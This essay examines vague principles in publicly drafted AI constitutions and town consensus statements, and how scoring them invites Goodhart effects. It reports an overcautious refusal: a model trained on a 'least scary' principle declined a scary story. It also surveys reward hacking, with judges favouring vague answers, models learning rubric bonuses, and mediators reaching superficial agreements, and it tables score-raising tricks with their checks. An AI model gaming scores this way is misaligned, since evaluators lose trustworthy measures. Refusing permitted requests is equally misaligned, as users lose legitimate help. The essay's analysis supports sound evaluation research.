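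About 1,000 US adults used a version of Pol.is to vote on rules for a chatbot, and they could also propose their own. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training could not put into practice, which left 275 statements. Pol.is sorted the voters into two opinion groups. Each statement's consensus score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.72.

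Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cutoff at about 0.723, so the statement in the example would have just missed it. They then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

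The finished constitution has 75 principles. Some are fairly definite, such as those that favour responses that identify themselves as coming from an AI, or that ask the user to clarify an unclear question. Others are extremely abstract. They tell the model to choose the response that:

- "has the most good qualities"
- "is most oriented towards the good"
- "is most worthwhile"
- "is most acceptable"

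None of these four passes the negation check, because nobody would ask for the less worthwhile response. The instruction format still makes them look as if they settle something, because a model that must choose between two responses will always pick one, however empty the principle. Nearly all the meaning of "worthwhile" then comes from the model rather than from the voters who supplied the word. This is Sunstein's problem of content from outsiders, with the model as the outsider.

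The consensus score also removed statements that would have settled a dispute. One put the common good before individual preferences and another put individual liberty before collective welfare, but neither had enough support in both groups. The constitution has a principle about encouraging the common good and another about respecting human autonomy, but none about which should prevail when they conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

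Huang and colleagues interpret the generally low polarisation of the votes as a sign of common ground. It could also mean that many of the statements were too general to divide anyone, and we can't tell from the votes alone which explanation is right. Huang and colleagues warn that people may agree on a high-level principle but disagree about how to implement it. They suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour or asking them to judge particular cases.

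The public's constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution told one. Voters may well have wanted a chatbot that doesn't threaten people and had no objection to ghost stories. A single response can't prove that the principle caused the refusal, but a disambiguation probe with two or three sample conversations would have shown whether voters wanted the model to refuse such requests.

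### One general principle or many specific ones?

A constitution may not need detail if a model can sensibly fill in the meaning of an abstract principle. Kundu and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training models on a very general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". According to the summary in *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), such general principles produced relatively harmless assistants, but specific principles were better for steering finer details of behaviour.

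This is good news for developers, but it shows little about agreement. The model could behave well because it had already learned much of what people consider good from its training data. Two groups with opposite views on free speech could both vote for "do what's best for humanity" and get the same chatbot, but its good behaviour would not show that they had agreed on anything the principle left out.

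To find out which principles work, Kyrychenko and colleagues had a language model apply 185 of them to pairs of responses and compared its choices with people's. Principles that described behaviour matched people's choices better than those that described traits, and positive wording did better than negative wording. After training, however, models followed negatively worded principles more reliably. The researchers also cut an existing constitution from 58 principles to 15, and the resulting model still did well on tests of safety, reasoning and mathematics. A long constitution may therefore contain much less than its length suggests. But the tests measured the model's performance, and a principle that doesn't affect a safety score might still matter to a minority of voters.

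Caputo compares such models to judges. A judge starts from rules and earlier decisions, and turns to values such as fairness when these leave more than one answer open. Each decision becomes a precedent that narrows the rule for the next judge, so an abstract law can become definite over time without anyone rewriting it. Caputo argues that AI developers should likewise pay more attention to how rules and cases work together. For a public constitution, that could mean publishing a set of decided cases with each principle. Voters could then see what "least scary" had come to mean, and object. Without such a record, the public can't correct a model's interpretation of the principle, even if that interpretation is consistent.

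*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes replacing broad principles with finer-grained values. A chatbot presents people with a situation, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, and interviews them about what they would pay attention to in order to respond well. It summarizes each answer as a short description of a value. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser about that situation. These judgments link the values into a network called the moral graph, which shows the values people consider wisest in each situation.

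Tying each value to a situation makes it harder for people to agree on a word while meaning different things by it. "Be supportive" would have to become something like "Notice whether she has someone she trusts to talk to." But a detailed value can still leave the decision open. Two people could both consider whom the girl trusts and still disagree about whether the chatbot should tell her where the nearest clinic is. The exclusion test would be as useful for these values as for broad principles.

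### Signs of a legitimate abstraction

The legal arguments suggest several checks a researcher could run. None is sufficient alone, because for each one a bad statement could pass or a good statement could fail.

First, readers should agree about the central cases, even if they disagree about unusual ones. At least one of the cases they agree is forbidden should also be something that somebody seriously wants. "No unreasonable driving" is a workable standard if everyone agrees that it forbids racing and allows an ambulance. Agreement alone isn't enough, because readers would also agree about a statement that lets the council do whatever it likes. Nor is it enough for a statement to forbid something, since even A forbids removing the pedestrian crossings.

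A second sign is that the group has named someone to settle the hard cases. C ("closed to cars at weekends only") would be easier to defend if it told the traffic committee to decide on exemptions by a certain date. But it was clear who would apply the Jacksonville ordinance, and that was part of the problem, so the group should also tell the decision-maker what to consider and require published reasons that people can challenge. Still, neighbours who agree to keep the noise down after ten can manage for years without an arbiter, so this sign matters most where people don't know each other or have a lot to lose.

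It also helps if the text lists what it leaves open. The public's constitution for the chatbot would be more candid with a sentence such as "We did not agree on whether liberty or the common good comes first." But a list of open questions can replace the agreement. The statement "The high street should be safe and pleasant. We leave open whether to close it, when, and for whom" is honest and excludes none of the ten policies. A group also can't list what it hasn't foreseen, so it would be unfair to mark down D for omitting delivery robots. A fair check covers only disputes that appear in the members' own opinions.

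Even a clear list is of little use if the endorsers haven't understood it. A researcher can ask them, "Does this statement settle whether delivery vans are exempt?" If most of C's endorsers answer yes, they have not knowingly postponed the question. Huang and colleagues told participants that their rules would "directly instruct" the chatbot, so some may have assumed that the rules would settle more than they did. Knowing about the postponement doesn't always make it fair, though. Ana and Ben might knowingly leave deliveries for later while the plumber, who wasn't invited, loses a month's work waiting for the answer. People whom the delay will harm should therefore have a say in it.

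Finally, a researcher can check whether the abstract wording was added to get rid of an objection. This requires the drafting history, which the Habermas Machine's public data include. Suppose a draft proposes a weekend closure, Eli objects, and the revision proposes a closure "at some times". The revision removes the proposal he objected to but leaves the disagreement unresolved, because it doesn't settle whether to close the street at weekends. But more general wording can also resolve an objection. If a draft exempts "ambulances" and somebody points out that this leaves out fire engines, changing the exemption to "emergency vehicles" is plainly an improvement, because it settles the case that prompted the objection.

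The drafting history may not reveal a proposal that the model left out from the start. If the model never proposed a weekend closure, no critique would mention one and no revision would remove it. The researcher therefore has to start with the members' opinions and check whether a proposal that several of them made reached a draft.

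## What happens when a system is optimised for one of these measures?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People and systems then find ways to raise the score without improving what it was meant to track.

How much this matters depends on whether the town publishes the scores beside each statement, uses them to choose among many drafts, or trains the drafting model on them.

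Publishing a score can be enough to change how people write. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* that companies expecting more machine readers avoid words in their filings that algorithms count as negative. The timing of two new tools, a word list published in 2011 and a language model released in 2018, helped them attribute the change to machine readers. If a council published a count of hedges, drafters would presumably replace "may" with equally weak wording that isn't counted.

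Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts adds more optimisation pressure. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as a system chooses from more candidates, the winner's score keeps rising, while its true quality first rises and then collapses. For example, if one draft in 200 contains a trick that earns the top score without committing the town to anything, the chance of getting at least one such draft is 5% among 10 drafts, 15% among 32 and 92% among 500. Adding drafts therefore mostly yields better statements at first, but once there are many, the system usually selects one that uses the trick. The paper proposes calibrating the strength of selection once against samples of true quality, which for the town would mean having people assess some of the statements by hand.

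Training adds the most pressure because it makes the model use a trick more often once that trick has earned a reward, so the model doesn't have to find it by chance each time.

### Raising each score without committing to anything

Each sentence in the third column could follow statement A ("The high street should be safe and pleasant for everyone"). None of them settles whether to close the street, when, or for whom.

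| Measure | Exploit | Sentence to add to A | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and specificity ratings | Give numbers and names on undisputed points | "The council should install 12 dark green benches by 1 May and pay for them from the parks budget." | Score only the claims that bear on a dispute |
| Exclusion rate | Rule out options nobody wants | "It should never become a racetrack or a rubbish tip." | Fix the list in advance and count the disputes settled |
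| Case tests | Permit everything, or settle only the easy cases | "The council may decide what this requires." | Count the cases prohibited and include contested ones |
| Swap tests | Use distinctive vocabulary | "This applies from the old bakery to the clock tower." | Mask names and paraphrase the statement |
| Coverage of proposals | List proposals without adopting them | "The council should consider closures at weekends and on weekdays, with exemptions for residents, disabled drivers and deliveries." | Ask whether the council could reject each proposal and still comply |
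| Reporting of disagreement | Use stock phrases about dissent | "Some of us had concerns, and we respect every point of view." | Ask outsiders to name the disputes |
| Disambiguation probes | Write readings that nobody minds | "For example, it could have better lighting." | Have people who disagree write the readings |

The benches come with a number, a deadline and a source of money, which should earn a 3 for specificity, the top score in Agora's rubric. Statement D ("closed to cars at weekends only, except to residents and disabled drivers") gets a 2. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on scoring rubrics written by language models, calls a criterion underspecified if a text can satisfy its stated conditions without meeting the intended standard, and Agora's "concrete parameter" fits this description.

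The sentence about the racetrack does not change the exclusion rate if the town keeps to its list of ten policies. A cleverer sentence would raise it even then: "It should not be closed on weekdays only unless deliveries are exempt, or all week with any exemption." This rules out the four closures that only Ana accepts, and she accepts five others. The exclusion rate rises from 0 to 0.4, but the three disputes are as open as before. The researcher can detect the trick by also counting the residents whose positions the statement contradicts, because that count is zero.

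Tests of factual accuracy have the same weakness. Many of them split a text into claims and report the share that a trusted source supports. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that he is human. Models trained to write obvious or repetitive claims easily scored above 80%. The proposed fix removes any claim that another claim entails, and weights the rest by how surprising they are:

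weight of a claim = −log P(claim, given what is true of anyone)

This resembles Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure of information, but with estimated probabilities in place of equal weights. Suppose readers are 99% sure that any statement about a high street would rule out a racetrack. Ruling it out then counts for only 0.014 bits, whereas ruling out the open street counts for a full bit if readers think there is a 50% chance that a statement would do so. Somebody has to estimate these probabilities.

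Software that judges entailment can also be fooled. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added content-free sentences to summaries and checked whether automatic scores for faithfulness to the source changed. Scores from an entailment model and from specially trained models rose, often by more than they did for a summariser that was actually more accurate. Scores from GPT-4o-mini, a prompted language model, hardly changed, but the model sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, the model scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% otherwise. A judge like this might treat statement C ("closed to cars at weekends only") as allowing deliveries because most closures do.

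A drafter who has seen the test cases can write a statement that answers only those cases. A statement that gives a verdict on each of 20 known vehicles would get a perfect DELTA score, since all readers would agree, but it would still leave the plumber's van unsettled if the van wasn't among the 20.

One stock sentence about dissent could earn Agora's point for acknowledging other perspectives, which is a third of the maximum quality score. The lighting example could raise a probe's score even more. If every reading concerns lamps, all five residents will probably accept every reading, which would make the survival rate 100%. The risk of an inflated score is greatest when one model writes both the statement and the readings.

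### Judges with preferences of their own

A drafting model doesn't need to understand these tricks to learn them. It only needs a judge that rewards them.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote chatbot answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or jargon, and tested which version automatic judges preferred. The judges were four reward models, which score answers during training, and three large language models. The judges preferred longer versions 60.1% of the time and versions formatted as lists 89.5% of the time. Across five features, they disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of comparisons.

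One of the features was vagueness, which the researchers defined as many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. On this feature, the reward models' preferences differed from people's more than half of the time, and the models favoured the vague versions more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims attract fewer penalties in the training data because they are harder to falsify. Being hard to falsify is also what made a sentence uninformative for Popper.

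The judges in this experiment picked the better answer to a question, usually about research on language technology, and did not rate specificity. Newer models may do better. Retraining reward models on examples that penalised the exaggerated versions reduced their disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a judge such a preference to see how quickly a model would exploit it. The judge gave a bonus for a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight training runs, the small language model they were training learned to collect the bonus. Its total score kept rising while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a test of health advice from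 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

The model learned to exploit the bonus for particular words after 116 steps on one dataset, where those words were slightly more common in good answers than in poor ones, and after 460 steps on another, where they were less common. Across the six runs, Wang and colleagues found that a model learns a trick sooner if the trick tends to accompany good work. Specificity scores are vulnerable to this because numbers and dates really are more common in statements that commit to something. A system trained on such scores might well learn early to add irrelevant numbers and dates.

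### Training on a list of criteria

The closest parallel to training on the coverage of proposals is a study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, using a list of criteria for each question. A cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which criteria each answer met. Three stronger models, which played no part in the training, checked its decisions.

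At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the cheap judge had just begun to credit. The share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On a separate medical test, the model's performance peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With a better and more expensive judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

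Two of the most common errors would matter for consensus statements. In 33% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer contained only some of what the criterion required. In 21%, it was merely on the right topic. A judge that made these errors would credit a statement with Eli's proposal if it called for a closure without the exemption he wants, or if it only mentioned deliveries.

Using a stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. After training with it on medical questions, the three checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without the criteria. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues note that 90.2% of the weight in the criteria they analysed rewarded an answer for containing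 something, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. They call their evidence correlational, but the mechanism is plausible. A list of participants' proposals has the same imbalance, because every proposal is something to include and nothing on the list penalises a statement for including them all without choosing.

### Superficial agreement in mediation

Mediation is closer to the town's problem because the parties have to agree on something. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI mediators using 972 real Chinese disputes, with language models playing the parties. A reward model classified each conversation by whether the dispute had got worse, stayed the same, improved or reached an explicit resolution.

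Wei and colleagues describe "short-cut resolutions", in which a mediator exploits the reward model by ending the conversation with a superficial agreement that doesn't address everyone's claims. In their example, Mr Li's cats have bitten Mrs Qiu, and she wants him to pay her medical costs. One mediator gets both to accept that he will pay part of them. Another announces that Mr Li bears the main responsibility and that both have agreed to compromise. Both conversations got the full reward of 1.0, but they differed on a second measure, which tracks how far each party moves from denial (0) towards acceptance (3). The average movement was 3.0 in the first conversation and 1.5 in the second.

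The example is weaker evidence of over-optimisation than it seems. The mediator that took the short cut was ChatGPT, which had been prompted but not trained on the reward, and Wei and colleagues don't report how often short cuts occurred. The example does show that the reward model couldn't distinguish between the two outcomes. The better agreement isn't very definite either, because "part of the medical costs" could mean 5% or 95%.

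When Wei and colleagues trained a mediator on the reward, its success rate rose from 76.9% to 90.7%, but the parties' average movement barely changed (0.97 to 0.99). The researchers also used the reward model to determine which cases counted as successes, so the higher success rate could partly reflect the mediator learning to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

People respond to such incentives too. The Agora students could win $50 if their policies received the most predicted support. One student in the control group told Ravi and colleagues about "trying to convolute the statement" instead of considering more points of view. Another student, who had access to the interviewees' explanations, added a subsidy for small businesses and complained that the model "acted like it never existed". Drafters have little reason to make a real concession if it doesn't raise predicted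 support.

### Defences and what they cost

The town can hide its cases and list of positions from the drafting model. This prevents the model from answering the test cases one by one, but the town needs fresh material for every question. Each score also leaks some information about the hidden material, so the town should select drafts with half of its cases and report results from the other half, which doubles the number of cases it has to collect. Hiding the cases doesn't help against a statement that permits everything, because such a statement scores well on any set of cases.

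Opponents can write the cases, because Dev and Eli have a strong incentive to find ones that a draft fails to settle, such as the van or the minibus. If each of the five residents writes four cases and all five judge them, DELTA's two questions require 200 answers per draft. However, someone who wants a draft to fail can invent absurd cases, such as a hearse that stops to deliver bread, so somebody has to decide which cases are fair.

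The decision about what counts as an exploit can matter more than the attack itself. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested eleven systems that write scoring rubrics by having an attacker produce answers that exploit the rubrics. The attacker succeeded in 8% to 26% of 150 test settings. The researchers then took one system's rubrics, kept the attacks and scores the same, and changed only the set-up that decides what counts as an exploit. The success rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the set-up. A town that reports how well its statement survived hostile cases should also publish who judged those cases and how.

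Using several measures together makes cheating harder if they have different weaknesses, as DELTA and the exclusion rate do. The town should report them separately instead of averaging them. The measures also need different sources of evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their cheap judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions of each kind. If one language model or several similar ones produce all the scores, a single trick may raise them all. Combining model judgments with residents' own verdicts is safer, though it takes more of the residents' time.

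The town could also set a minimum instead of maximising a score. For example, a draft might have to exclude at least half of the ten policies, and the most widely endorsed draft that passes would win. Detail beyond the minimum earns no credit, so the system has less incentive to pad. It can still reach the minimum with a trick, and any cut-off is hard to justify. Some groups will also miss the minimum because they agree on too little. If the residents agree only on statement B ("closed to cars at some times"), which excludes one policy, the town has to accept B or go without a statement.

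Finally, people can read the winning statements. If 5% of the winners contain a trick, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the chance falls to about 40%, so auditors should also read the highest-scoring statements, where tricks are most likely. They also need the members' opinions to recognise irrelevant details such as the benches. An audit is probably the best protection against tricks nobody has thought of, but it is slow, and confident wording and irrelevant detail can mislead auditors too.

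### Precision that nobody asked for

Some of these defences encourage the opposite error. A system that has to be specific can invent details: "The high street should be closed to cars from 10:15 to 16:45 at weekends only, except to residents and disabled drivers, with a fine of £70." This statement commits the town to a lot, but no resident mentioned the hours or the fine.

The exclusion rate can't detect this, because it doesn't depend on who asked for a detail. Similarly, the medical answers in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues became longer during training and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

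A researcher can check for invented precision by counting how many of a statement's definite details come from the members' opinions. In the example, two of the four do. The weekend closure and the exemption come from Ben's opinion, but the hours and the fine don't come from anyone's. In Statement D, both details come from members' opinions.

A low share isn't always a fault, because a good compromise may contain something that nobody proposed. For example, Eli might give up his demand for a weekday closure if the closure started at ten and vans could deliver before then. The drafter should therefore mark untraced details instead of deleting them all, and ask the members to accept or reject each one before they endorse the whole statement. For five members, two such details would require ten answers, but 30 would require 150, and tired members may start accepting whatever they see.
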